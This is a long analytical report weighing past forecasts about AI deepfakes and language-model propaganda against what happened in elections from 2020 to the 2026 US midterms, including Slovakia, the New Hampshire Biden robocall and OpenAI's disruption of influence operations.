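Barrett also quoted an early 2019 forecast by the US intelligence agencies that adversaries would "probably" try to use deepfakes or similar technology to make convincing false images, audio and video for influence campaigns. The forecast was partly right. Foreign networks used AI-generated faces as profile pictures for invented people in 2020, but no convincing foreign fake of a candidate came to light.

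### Did the warnings prevent the harm?

João Paulo Meneses, a Portuguese media researcher, accepted that the warnings were apparently exaggerated, but argued that the exaggeration created a climate in which malicious deepfakes could not succeed. He named four factors: social networks intervened more, legislators passed laws, AI was still hard to use, and the public was more alert to disinformation. After the election, Barrett similarly suggested that "the warnings may have worked" by convincing would-be forgers that others would quickly expose them.

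New rules may have discouraged forgers from using AI video. In January 2020 Facebook announced that it would remove AI-generated video that misled people about what somebody had said, and Twitter adopted a broader rule in February. A California law against materially deceptive media about candidates within 60 days of an election took effect at about the same time, and Texas also passed a law. A forger who knew that filters were looking for AI video but would let ordinary editing through had a reason to choose ordinary editing.

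But the 2018 midterms had no damaging deepfakes either, and none of those rules or laws existed then. Meneses quotes the view that most of the world had made "minimal commitment" to fighting malicious deepfakes. If American precautions had kept them out of the 2020 election, more should have appeared in countries that took fewer precautions, but Grossman found few in elections anywhere. Neither comparison is conclusive, because a midterm attracts less foreign interest than a presidential race, and somebody who wanted to disrupt an election in 2020 may have cared mainly about the American one.

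The platforms were also poorly equipped to stop a good fake. Facebook ran a contest for detection software, and the best entry could tell real videos from fakes only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing on an even mix (Kahn, 2020, *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*). Facebook's chief technology officer argued that an imperfect detector would still deter less skilled people. Meneses suggests that algorithms "very likely" stopped several deepfakes before anybody saw them, but he gives no example, and the contest result makes it doubtful that they stopped many. Twitter reported that it had labelled 300,000 misleading posts around the election, but its summary did not mention deepfakes.

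The laws covered only two states, neither of which was among the three that decided the election, and state law can do little to an operator in St Petersburg. The federal act of December 2019 ordered a report on foreign deepfakes, required the government to notify Congress about them, and set up a prize for deepfake detection.

The difficulty of making a good fake explains more, and Meneses concedes that the difficulty was at least partly independent of the warnings. A convincing fake of a particular person required training footage, computing time and skill, and its maker risked leaving traces. People with the skill had little interest in politics. Nearly 50,000 deepfakes were online by June 2020, more than four times as many as a year earlier, and most were pornographic.

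The next four years also count against Meneses's account. The warnings grew louder in 2023, and the technology companies signed their accord in February 2024. If alarm had kept fakes away in 2020, there should have been even fewer afterwards. Instead, fake recordings of politicians became common as soon as anyone could clone a voice cheaply. GIJN's *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes* cites reports of cloned voices aimed at elections in India, the UK, Nigeria, Sudan and Ethiopia. The warnings did not prevent these fakes, though they may have limited the damage.

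The scenario for 2020 still counts as a miss, and the evidence that people's precautions caused it to fail is weak.

### Slovakia, September 2023

The closest match to the scenario came in Slovakia, almost three years after the American election. On 28 September 2023, two days before the parliamentary election, a fake recording spread on social media in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. In another fake, he seemed to plan to raise the price of beer.

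Both Šimečka and Tódová's newspaper quickly denounced the recording as a fake, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs that AI had made it. But Slovakia has a 48-hour silence before the polls open, during which politicians and the media are supposed to stop campaigning and commenting. The recording appeared at about the time a rebuttal became hardest to publish. Facebook's rule of January 2020 did not cover it, because the rule applied to what "a subject of the video" seemed to say, and this fake was only sound.

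The recording therefore met most of the conditions forecasters had described. It sounded plausible, it came out just before the vote, and the last polls had put the two leading parties close together. It also fit Chesney and Citron's definition, which included audio, whereas Barrett had predicted fake video.

Progressive Slovakia lost, with 18.0% of the vote. Smer, the party of former prime minister Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine, won 22.9%. Commentators abroad began to describe the election as the first that a deepfake had swung.

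The fake is unlikely to have decided who came first, though it could have. Smer beat Progressive Slovakia by about 148,000 votes out of nearly three million. To change the winner, the fake would have had to make about 74,000 people switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, or keep about 148,000 Progressive Slovakia supporters at home. Smer had also led most polls that year, so its victory can be explained without the fake.

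Part of the surprise came from two election-night exit polls that put Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead. Pollsters questioned people who had just voted, two days after the recording appeared, so the polls already reflected any votes it had changed. The gap between the polls and the count must have another cause, such as Smer voters who declined to answer, and is not evidence that the fake worked.

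*Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, also disputes the popular account. It points to conditions that had already made Slovak voters especially receptive to pro-Russian disinformation. On this view, any success the recording had came from telling some voters what they were ready to hear. A forged document or a rumour might have had the same effect, so it is harder to credit the technology with the result. The recording may still have had some effect.

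The forecast that somebody would release a deceptive fake just before a national vote came true in Slovakia, three years after the election that most forecasters had named. There is no good evidence that the fake changed the outcome. Chesney and Citron had also predicted that such fakes would more often "cast a shadow of illegitimacy" over an election. That partly came true in Slovakia, although much of the doubt about the election's legitimacy came from commentators who claimed that a deepfake had decided the vote.

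### Last-minute fakes in 2024 and 2025

By August 2023, political experts at the University of Virginia were warning that campaigns could release deepfake attack ads at the last minute to turn an election, according to *Is That Real?* (McKenzie, 2023). Diálogo Político (2025) called the earlier warnings "overblown or at least premature", since relatively few people saw any deepfakes in most of the 2024 elections.

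Taiwan voted first among the places where observers expected trouble. On polling day, 13 January 2024, a network that Microsoft linked to China posted a recording in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seemed to endorse a candidate. Gou had been in the race himself until November. YouTube removed the recording before many people had heard it, and Lai Ching-te won, as the polls had suggested. *Generative Propaganda* reports interviews with fact-checkers, journalists and officials, held in Taiwan from 20 December to 19 January. Most interviewees had expected deceptive fakes of candidates, but few had seen any.

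In New Hampshire a cloned Biden voice told Democrats not to vote two days before the primary, and turnout was high all the same.

A new kind of late fake appeared in Bangladesh, which voted on 7 January 2024. Fake videos that circulated around polling day showed two independent parliamentary candidates, Abdullah Nahid Nigar and Beauty Begum, withdrawing from their races. Nigar still won her seat, and Begum lost. Because the main opposition party was boycotting the election, no fake could have changed who governed the country. The journalist Ingram, writing about the Bangladeshi fakes and the New Hampshire call, found good reasons to doubt that such hoaxes had much effect on people's beliefs or votes.

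Schiff and Citron had imagined a scandal, such as a bribe or a shocking remark. The American experiments suggest that supporters would resist thinking badly of their candidate. A false withdrawal avoids that resistance because it only has to convince them that a vote for the candidate would be wasted. The candidate can easily disprove it by appearing and denying it, so it is useful only in the last hours or days before the vote.

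The same tactic appeared twice in 2025. In the week of Ireland's presidential election on 24 October, a fake video news bulletin from the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. Connolly condemned it as an attempt to mislead voters, and Meta removed it from Facebook before polling day. She won with 63% of the vote, so any votes the video lost her were far too few to change the result.

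The contest in Buenos Aires was closer. On the night of 17 May 2025, hours before the city elected half its legislature, accounts on X spread an AI video of Mauricio Macri, Argentina's former president. In it, he seemed to announce that Silvia Lospennato, his party's leading candidate, had withdrawn, and to ask her supporters to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Macri and Lospennato denied it that night, and the city's electoral authorities ordered X to remove the posts.

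Adorni came first with about 30%, the Peronist Leandro Santoro had 27%, and Lospennato had 16%. The fake cannot explain why Lospennato came third, since she finished more than 11 points behind Santoro. It could in theory explain why Adorni beat Santoro by just under three points, but only if roughly one in ten of Adorni's voters had switched from Lospennato because of the video. That is a large share for a clip that its target denied within hours. Even then, the gain would have been mostly symbolic, because the city awards seats in proportion to votes and first place was worth perhaps one seat more than second.

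## Cloned voices and invented footage in US campaigns

The fake news bulletin that had Catherine Connolly withdrawing from Ireland's presidential race was not a new idea. American experts had described something very close to it more than two years earlier, in Associated Press' *AI presents political peril for 2024 with threat to mislead voters* (2023). The reporters, Klepper and Swenson, listed four things that somebody could do to voters with the new generators:

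- call them automatically, in a candidate's voice, and tell them to vote on the wrong date
- circulate a recording in which a candidate confesses to a crime or expresses racist views
- make a video of a speech or interview that the person never gave
- make a picture that looks like a local news report and says, falsely, that a candidate has dropped out

All four are warnings, but they are specific enough to check against the 2024 US campaign. The last column shows how each would have scored as a forecast.

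| Scenario of May 2023 | The 2024 US campaign | Verdict, if it had been a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Robocall in a candidate's voice | A cloned Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats to save their votes for November | Hit |
| Recorded confession or racist remark | No prominent case in the presidential race | Miss |
| Speech or interview that never took place | A cloned Kamala Harris mocked herself in a parody that Elon Musk shared without its label | Partial hit |
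| Fake local news report of a withdrawal | No prominent case | Miss |

Both forecasts that failed in the United States came true in other countries. The Slovak recording of September 2023, in which Michal Šimečka seemed to plan to rig the vote, was a fake confession, and fake withdrawal announcements appeared in Bangladesh, Ireland and Buenos Aires. Something close to the second scenario had already happened in the United States before the article came out. Kahn (2023), in *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech*, described how a Twitter account calling itself Chicago Lakefront News posted a picture of the candidate Paul Vallas on 27 February 2023, the eve of Chicago's mayoral election, with a fake recording in which he seemed to make light of killings by the police. Vallas came first the next day and lost the run-off in April.

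In the presidential race, people who wanted to invent a scandal used other methods. According to Tuquero, a Russian network used a staged video of a supposed victim to accuse Harris of a hit-and-run crash.

### Forecasts after the Republican advertisement

On 25 April 2023, about three weeks before the Associated Press article appeared, the Republican National Committee released the first national advertisement of the AI era. The video came out hours after Biden announced that he was running again. It used AI-generated pictures of an attack on Taiwan, boarded-up shops and soldiers patrolling American streets to show what might follow his re-election. The committee stated that AI had made the pictures, and nobody could have taken them for news.

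Petko Stoyanov, a technology executive at the security company Forcepoint, told the Associated Press that other campaigns and foreign adversaries would not be so open about using AI. His forecast was correct. Campaigns have seldom disclosed their use of AI since, even in paid advertisements.

A.J. Nash, of the cybersecurity firm ZeroFox, said that cheap fake audio and video, spread through social platforms, was "going to have a major impact". This forecast can't be scored because "impact" could mean an effect on votes in 2024, which no evidence supports, or a broader effect on politics, which could include the laws that 16 states passed about AI in campaigns. Eric Schmidt's forecast can't be scored either. Google's former chief executive told CNBC in June 2023 that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting people from AI fakes.

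A caption in Kahn's article, published before the Republican advertisement, says that people expected AI tools to "turbocharge" misinformation aimed at voters. The caption sets no threshold either, but its forecast is hard to reconcile with the News Literacy Project's finding of AI in 6% of viral falsehoods about the race.

### The New Hampshire robocall

The first scenario came true eight months later. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats received a call in what sounded like Biden's voice. The voice used one of his favourite words, "malarkey", asked them to save their vote for the November election, and said that voting on Tuesday would only help the Republicans to elect Donald Trump. The call ended with "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday" (NY1, 2024).

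The message was false, since a person who votes in a primary can vote again in November. But it was cleverly chosen, because voters might well have been unsure whether Biden wanted them to turn out. His name was not on the ballot, because the national party had given South Carolina the first official primary and New Hampshire was holding its own earlier anyway. His supporters were running a write-in campaign instead. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former head of the state party who was helping that campaign.

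Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, created the voice. A client sent him a script, and he fed it to ElevenLabs' speech generator along with recordings of Biden. It took 20 minutes and cost $1, and the client paid him $150. Estimates of the number of calls range from about 5,000, according to AARP, to an upper limit of 25,000, according to the state's investigators.

*‘What a bunch of malarkey’* (Swenson and Weissert, 2024) reported that New Hampshire's attorney general opened an investigation on the Monday, before anyone had voted. Phone calls leave records that social media posts do not, because each phone company that carries a call knows which company handed it over. An industry group that traces illegal robocalls used this chain to trace the calls to a Texas carrier, Lingo Telecom, and its customer Life Corporation, which had placed them. By 6 February the attorney general had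 named both companies.

Later that month, Carpenter told NBC News that the client who ordered the calls was Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination. Phillips denied any knowledge of the scheme and denounced Kramer, according to News21. Within days, Kramer admitted his role. He said he had wanted to alert the country to the dangers of AI, and boasted that $500 had bought him $5 million worth of attention and regulation.

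The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone calls, responded on 8 February by ruling that a cloned voice counts as an "artificial" voice under the existing law on robocalls, so callers need the recipient's consent. In May it proposed a $6 million fine for Kramer, which it confirmed in September. New Hampshire prosecutors also charged him in May with 13 felonies for voter suppression and 13 lesser offences for impersonating a candidate. Lingo Telecom agreed to pay $1 million. The League of Women Voters sued Kramer and the companies that delivered the calls.

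On 13 June 2025 a jury in Belknap County acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. He had argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the national party had refused to recognise the primary. He also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not entered the race in New Hampshire. After the verdict he said he would not pay the FCC's fine.

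The call almost certainly did not change the result. Biden won with about 79,000 write-in votes to roughly 24,000 for Phillips. Even if all 25,000 calls had reached different Biden supporters who then stayed home, their votes would only have widened his lead of about 55,000. Nobody knows how many people believed the voice. The robocall shows that a fake was easy to make and spread, but it is not evidence for the other two of the four steps.

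Tuquero writes that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who studies deepfakes, told her there was no large last-minute campaign in 2024 to mislead people about polling places. He partly credited laws, bans and public warnings.

That explanation is plausible for robocalls. The penalties were public months before the general election, and the caller was easier to trace than an anonymous account on X. The acquittal came too late to encourage imitators in 2024. But Kramer's method also offered little advantage. The Brennan Center uses the case of Douglass Mackey, an online influencer, to show that somebody who wants to keep voters at home doesn't need a cloned voice. During Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, he posted a fake advertisement telling her Black supporters that they could vote from home. A federal jury convicted him in 2023, but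 an appeals court threw out the conviction in 2025.

### Harris's cloned voice and Taylor Swift's false endorsement

In July 2024, a conservative YouTuber put a clone of Harris's voice over footage from one of her own ads and had her call herself a diversity hire. He labeled the video a parody, but Musk shared it without the label on X, which he owns, and his post got more than 100 million views. The script was so hostile to Harris that few people can have believed she said it. The video is a partial hit for the forecasts because it was a fake speech with an enormous audience, but it was more like a political cartoon than the deception the experts had in mind.

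The Associated Press article also included a scenario from the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, in which a fake Elon Musk called voters and told them whom to support. The nearest thing to a false celebrity endorsement in 2024 came from Trump, who posted a set of pictures on his own network, Truth Social, on 18 August. They showed young women in "Swifties for Trump" T-shirts and the singer Taylor Swift, dressed as Uncle Sam, asking people to vote for him. Trump wrote, "I accept!" Most of the pictures were fakes, although at least one showed a real supporter.

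Swift responded on 10 September, minutes after the debate between Trump and Harris. According to the Partnership on AI, she wrote on Instagram that the false endorsement had revived her fears about AI and that the way to fight misinformation was with the truth. She then endorsed Harris. In the next 24 hours, about 400,000 people followed her link to the government's voter information site.

Swift had supported Biden in 2020 and might have endorsed Harris anyway, but she said the pictures were one reason she spoke publicly. A fake endorsement, like a fake withdrawal, is easy to deny, and Trump posted the pictures eleven weeks before the vote, which left her plenty of time to do so. There is no evidence that they won him any votes, and they may have lost him some.

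### From $50,000 to $187 million

The Republican advertisement of April 2023 looked like the first of many, and for a while others followed. In June 2023 the presidential campaign of Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, mixed real photographs of Trump with AI pictures of him embracing Anthony Fauci, the health official whom many Republicans blamed for pandemic restrictions. News Literacy Matters' *How could AI-generated content impact the 2024 election?* includes this example. In July a group supporting DeSantis cloned Trump's voice to read out something Trump had written. Gueorguieva and colleagues mention an earlier case, in which a candidate for mayor in Louisiana partly blamed a deepfake advertisement for his loss in a 2022 race.

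*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated advertisements in the whole 2024 cycle. Anyone who took the Republican video as a sign that such advertisements would be common in 2024 was wrong.

The forecasts would have been right two years later. The project began publishing counts for the midterms in May 2026, and each was far higher than the last.

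| Count | Ads | Spending | Republican share of ads | Ads without an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 52% |
| 4 September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| To 11 October 2026 | 220 | $137 million | 81% | Over 70% |
| Reported 12 November 2026 | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Not given |

The first two rows come from the Wesleyan Media Project's releases *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the third comes from Rogelberg. The last comes from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026), which summarises a story by the journalism institute Poynter.

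The 90% is probably a share of spending. By 11 October Republicans had accounted for 81% of the advertisements and 88% of the spending. They could have reached 90% of the spending by continuing as before, but reaching 90% of the advertisements would have required about 200 more from them in a few weeks and none from anyone else.

The forecast of AI attack advertisements was therefore early, partly because of the tools available at the time. In 2024 a campaign could easily generate a still picture or a voice, but OpenAI did not release its video generator, Sora, to the public until a month after the election. Google's Veo 3, which produces video with matching speech, followed in May 2025.

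Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, gave Rogelberg a different explanation. The technology had been around for a couple of years, he said, but campaigns adopt new methods slowly because they worry about ethics and how their own voters will react. Both explanations fit the timing. Ridout's also helps explain the gap between the parties, since any campaign could buy the same tools. He thinks Republican voters were readier to accept AI because leaders like Trump had praised the industry. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) adds that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy and their own jobs.

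Legal restrictions explain less of why AI was uncommon in the 2024 advertisements. If state laws had kept it out, more laws should have kept it out of the midterms. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) reports that by October 2026 four states banned certain uses of deepfakes in political advertisements and 27 more required some form of disclosure. Spending on AI advertisements had still risen more than a thousandfold.

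The companies' restrictions may have mattered more in 2024. OpenAI banned political campaigning with its tools, and both OpenAI and Meta said they had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for pictures of the candidates. But campaigns could use other generators, and Tuquero's colleagues easily got Meta's generator to make pictures supporting the false story about Haitians eating pets.

### How the advertisements are counted

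The Wesleyan researchers find AI advertisements by following news reports that mention them, searching for advertisements with an AI disclaimer, and having their student coders, who already watch political advertising, flag anything that looks generated. The team then confirms the flagged ones. For each advertisement on the list, the researchers add the tracking firm AdImpact's estimate of what the sponsor paid to show it on broadcast television, streaming services and websites.

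This method misses a lot because federal law doesn't require a disclaimer, and neither do many states. Michael Franz, another of the project's directors, said that his team catches obvious deepfakes, such as a Republican candidate for governor of Maine holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama pats him on the back. It misses less obvious uses, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage, and these may well be the most common. The totals also leave out free posts, and the sponsor pays nothing for views that come from people sharing a clip. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online advertisement with millions of views in which James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, wears a dress and sings about transgender children to a tune from *The Sound of Music*.

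The $187 million figure underestimates AI use but overestimates deception, because the project counts the full cost of showing any advertisement that AI generated or enhanced, however small AI's part in it. One of the advertisements against Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, shows the Tooth Fairy complaining that she can no longer afford the job, which would not deceive anyone.

Some of the rise from 33 advertisements to 164 also came from more thorough searching, because the project had only just begun coding when it published its first count in May. The 2024 figure may be an undercount too, because there were fewer news reports and disclaimers then to help researchers find AI advertisements. But even if the researchers missed 99% of the spending in 2024, the true figure would have been at most $5 million, and $187 million is still 37 times as much.

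The $187 million is a small share of political ad spending. It would be a little under 2% of the roughly $10.8 billion that AdImpact had projected for the whole midterm cycle. As of May, AI ads accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on races for Congress and governor.

### What the advertisements of 2026 showed

Many of them put a real opponent in an invented scene. Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican group, showed Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, having beauty treatments, to mock his campaign's spending on hair and make-up. Another group fabricated a family photograph for Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, and showed him playing a board game with a "Death to America" card. In Kentucky's Republican primary, invented footage showed the congressman Thomas Massie holding hands with two left-wing Democrats and checking into a hotel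 with them. Massie said that his opponents were hoping older voters wouldn't notice, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Other advertisements show a fake version of the opponent speaking. One for Ken Paxton, the Republican in the Texas Senate race, shows Talarico scribbling in a Bible with a crayon and announcing that God was non-binary. In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity's campaign for governor made one in which her opponent, Josh Shapiro, boasts of fast-tracking data centres after taking $5 million from their backers. The fake Shapiro also discloses that AI made the advertisement.

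The hardest cases to judge paired real words with false footage. The National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, showed an AI-generated Talarico reciting to the camera posts he had written years earlier, including one that called radicalised white men the greatest domestic terrorist threat. The Express Tribune (2026) noted that the "AI-generated" label was in small type in a corner. The clip is a deepfake as defined here, since he never said those words aloud. It also added comments he had not written, in which he agreed with himself, so a viewer who believed it would be misled about how he now talked about the post.

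Campaigns did similar things before AI, with actors, ominous narrators and quotations cut off halfway. Scott Brennen, a researcher on technology policy, told Jackson (2026) that the law should treat a deceptive advertisement the same way whether the deception came from AI, Photoshop or an actor. That is a good argument about deception, but a deepfake also makes a scene look like evidence, because viewers see Talarico's own face instead of an actor impersonating him.

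The third scenario from 2023, a video of a speech that the person never gave, occurred many times in 2026. Most of the known sponsors were candidates and party groups, which bought television time and put their names on the videos. The experts had feared anonymous forgers.

### Disclosure

Candidates used AI much less in their ordinary material than the advertising figures might suggest, and the parties hardly differed. Gueorguieva and colleagues scored each campaign from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how much of its content their detectors attributed to AI. Republicans scored about 5% higher than Democrats. Incumbents scored 20% lower than their challengers, a gap of only 0.014 on the scale but the largest the researchers found. The Democrats' reluctance seems to have been about AI advertisements, or specific to 2026, more than about AI in general, since their written material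 was about as likely as the Republicans' to come from a chatbot.

Campaigns disclosed almost none of the AI content on their websites. The researchers searched all the text from the sites and found one disclosure, which said that the site contained AI content but not where. Spending reports did not help much, since only four of the 129 candidates who reported paying for AI tools had bought software that makes images, audio or video, and people who use free tools have no spending to report.

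The researchers found no overall association between state laws and the amount of AI content when they compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, and with candidates elsewhere in the same year. Candidates for federal office used slightly less AI content where a law applied, but candidates for state and local office did not, and the researchers caution that the federal result does not show that the laws caused the change. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content shortly before an election, so a campaign can fill its website with AI text without breaking them. In 2025, one chamber of the Texas legislature passed a broader bill to require disclosure of AI and substantially altered images in political advertisements, but it did not become law. The Texas Tribune (2026) found candidates using AI freely in the primaries the next spring.

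Sponsors have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. In an experiment that Marketplace (2024) reported before the 2024 election, AI labels on political advertisements tended to hurt the candidates who ran them. People who saw Michigan's label, which calls an advertisement "manipulated", generally thought of video editing. They assumed AI only when the label named it, as Florida's does.

The share of AI advertisements with disclaimers fell during the midterms, but this is weak evidence that sponsors became more secretive. In May the researchers relied heavily on disclaimers to find AI advertisements, so their first list included many labelled ones. As the coders caught up, they added the unlabelled ones.

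Disclosure may not protect voters much in any case. Brennen told Jackson that people typically don't notice the labels.

### Did the advertisements change votes?

After the midterms, NPR concluded that AI-generated ads had not swayed voters (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). It cited heavy losses up and down the ballot for Republicans, who had paid for nearly all the ads. It also cited the victory of Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, in Texas, where no Democrat had won a Senate race since 1988.

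These results rule out an effect large enough to save the Republicans, but not a smaller one. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and a national swing against the president's party may have hidden whatever the advertisements achieved. Judging by results could also make the advertisements look effective. Massie lost his primary in May after the advertisement with the hotel, but that doesn't show that AI beat him, since Trump had endorsed his opponent and the two sides and their allies had spent $33 million. Measuring the effect would require showing an advertisement to randomly chosen voters, withholding it from others, and comparing how the two groups voted.

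Experiments on opinions, which are easier to run, suggest that AI footage works about as well as other footage. Researchers at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes swayed people as effectively as real media and that viewers rated them at least as credible, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. This is compatible with NPR's verdict and with the 2020 experiments in which a deepfake scandal deceived people no more than a written one. If an advertisement's effect depends on the message rather than the medium, a campaign that switches to AI gets a cheaper advertisement with the usual small effect.

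An advertisement can also work on people who know it is fake. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that its emotional effect can persist after viewers recognise it as synthetic. If that is right, the third of the four steps, belief, is not always necessary, and a caricature of Talarico with a crayon could lose him votes even if it deceived nobody.

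Using AI can also hurt the campaign that does it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said that the left and right both distrust AI, and that Paxton might have done better to rely on Talarico's real quotations. Dislike of AI was growing among Republicans. A Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites found 63% of them opposed to data centres in their area.

Campaigns may have had other reasons to make the videos. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, a commentary from the polling site FiftyPlusOne, discusses Spencer Pratt, a reality-television star who ran for mayor of Los Angeles with a stream of AI videos. Its author speculates that such videos are aimed mostly at influencers who already like the candidate and will share them. That can bring donations and a national following, though neither helps much in a city election. This would explain why the videos became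 common so quickly with so little sign that they moved voters, but it fits free posts better than the television time that made up much of the $187 million.

Republican strategists were undeterred by the losses and told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had much left to try.

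## Machine-written propaganda from foreign states

The candidates and party groups that bought AI advertisements in 2026 put their names on them. Other forecasts concerned people who would hide their identity, mainly foreign governments, and use text, which is even cheaper to produce than video. The forecasters argued that once software could write, a state would no longer need hundreds of employees to pose as another country's citizens, because a few people could flood an election with varied and convincing text.

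Forecasters usually had Russia's Internet Research Agency in mind, and mostly assumed that writing was the main expense of such an operation. At its height in the 2016 US campaign, the agency had 400 people publishing almost 1,000 pieces of content a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, a 2025 study. The agency's content reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users. The staffing and output figures work out to two or three pieces a week per employee, so either the count leaves out much of the output or most of the staff did something other than write.

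### The forecasts from 2019 to 2023

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on 8 million web pages, but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned of misuses including misleading news articles, impersonation, and posts faked in bulk. The company admitted that GPT-2 often needed a few tries to produce a good passage and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

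OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. After six months, it planned to publish the full model unless a partner's findings or signs of misuse changed its mind, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. By then it had found no malicious use and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports. It released the full model that November. Withholding it can't have prevented much, since other groups already had it. Propagandists probably saw little use for the model.

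GPT-3, released to selected users in 2020, was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested it on six disinformation tasks. *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, their May 2021 report, found that it excelled at writing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, and could rewrite news articles with a new slant. In a survey, the share of respondents opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages on the subject that GPT-3 had written and people had selected. But the researchers showed the messages directly to respondents, while a propagandist would have to find a way to reach readers.

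The CSET researchers concluded that GPT-3 would help human propagandists without replacing them all. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their view that no existing system could replace "the entirety" of the Russian agency. They warned of a flood of automated messages, which they called plausible but not inevitable. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory also warned that synthetic text could "stitch a blanket of pervasive lies", according to Tech Policy Press' *Assessing the risks of language model deepfakes to democracy*.

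On 10 March 2021 the FBI told companies that malicious actors would "almost certainly" use synthetic content in cyber and foreign influence operations within 12 to 18 months, according to *FBI Warns That Deepfakes Will Be Used Increasingly in Foreign Influence Operations* (Sewell, 2021). On 16 March 2022 hackers used a Ukrainian news site to post a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. The forecast was correct, but it was easy to make because foreign networks had already used AI-generated faces for invented people in 2020.

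Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, went furthest. His *What 2026 looks like*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2021, is a year-by-year story in which AI propaganda improves surprisingly fast and people come to remember 2021 as a golden age with less censorship, conformism and polarisation. Much of the propaganda in the story comes from whoever controls each part of the internet, not from foreign spies. The story gives no measure of conformism, so this part can't be scored. Kokotajlo reviewed the story after ChatGPT came out. He had become a bit less worried about AI propaganda, without being sure why, and thought it too early to tell whether events had diverged from his account. The evidence from 2024 favours his later, less worried view.

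### When a model is cheaper than a writer

The most detailed forecasts came from Goldstein and colleagues in January 2023. They divided influence operations into actors (who runs them), behaviour (how) and content (what people see), and made seven predictions across the three. They hedged many of their scenarios, but they also made an undated forecast, writing that they believed language models "will improve the content, reduce the cost, and increase the scale of campaigns".

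Goldstein and colleagues supported it with a small cost model. Suppose a propagandist earns w an hour and can write L_h posts in that time, or review L_r posts that a language model has written. A share p of the language model's posts are good enough to use, and each post costs c to generate. A human-written post costs w / L_h. To get one usable post from the language model, the propagandist must generate and review 1/p posts on average, which costs (w / L_r + c) / p. If c is close to zero, the language model is cheaper whenever L_r / L_h is greater than 1/p.

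A propagandist might be able to write 10 posts an hour or review 100. If one machine-written post in five is usable, an hour of reviewing gives 20 posts, twice as many as writing. If only one in twenty is usable, it gives five, and writing by hand is faster. Better models produce a larger share of usable posts, so the case for using them has grown stronger every year.

However, the formula covers only producing a post. It leaves out the accounts that publish the post, the followers who might see it, and the work of keeping platforms from deleting it.

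### What propagandists did with language models in 2024

OpenAI can see its customers' requests, and in May 2024 it began publishing details about customers who used its models for propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes five operations that the company had cut off in three months. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran, and an Israeli company called STOIC ran the fifth. Their operators used the models to write comments, translate and proofread articles, invent names and biographies for fake accounts, and debug code. They produced more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have alone. Some also generated replies to their own posts to make a conversation look busy. A few carelessly published the model's refusals of their requests.

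None of the five operations found much of an audience. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, a Brookings measure of an operation's impact from 1 to 6. None scored above 2, the rating for an operation that posts on several platforms but whose posts no genuine community takes up. One of the five was Spamouflage, a Chinese network that had been active for years. OpenAI's investigators appeared to be the only people who had seen some of its posts.

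By October the company had disrupted more than 20 deceptive operations that year, hackers included. Four of these had posted about elections, according to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024):

- An Iranian network wrote articles and comments about the US race. It mixed in remarks on fashion and beauty, perhaps to seem more authentic, as OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* notes.
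- Accounts in Rwanda generated comments about that country's own election.
- STOIC commented on India's election for less than 24 hours before OpenAI stopped it.
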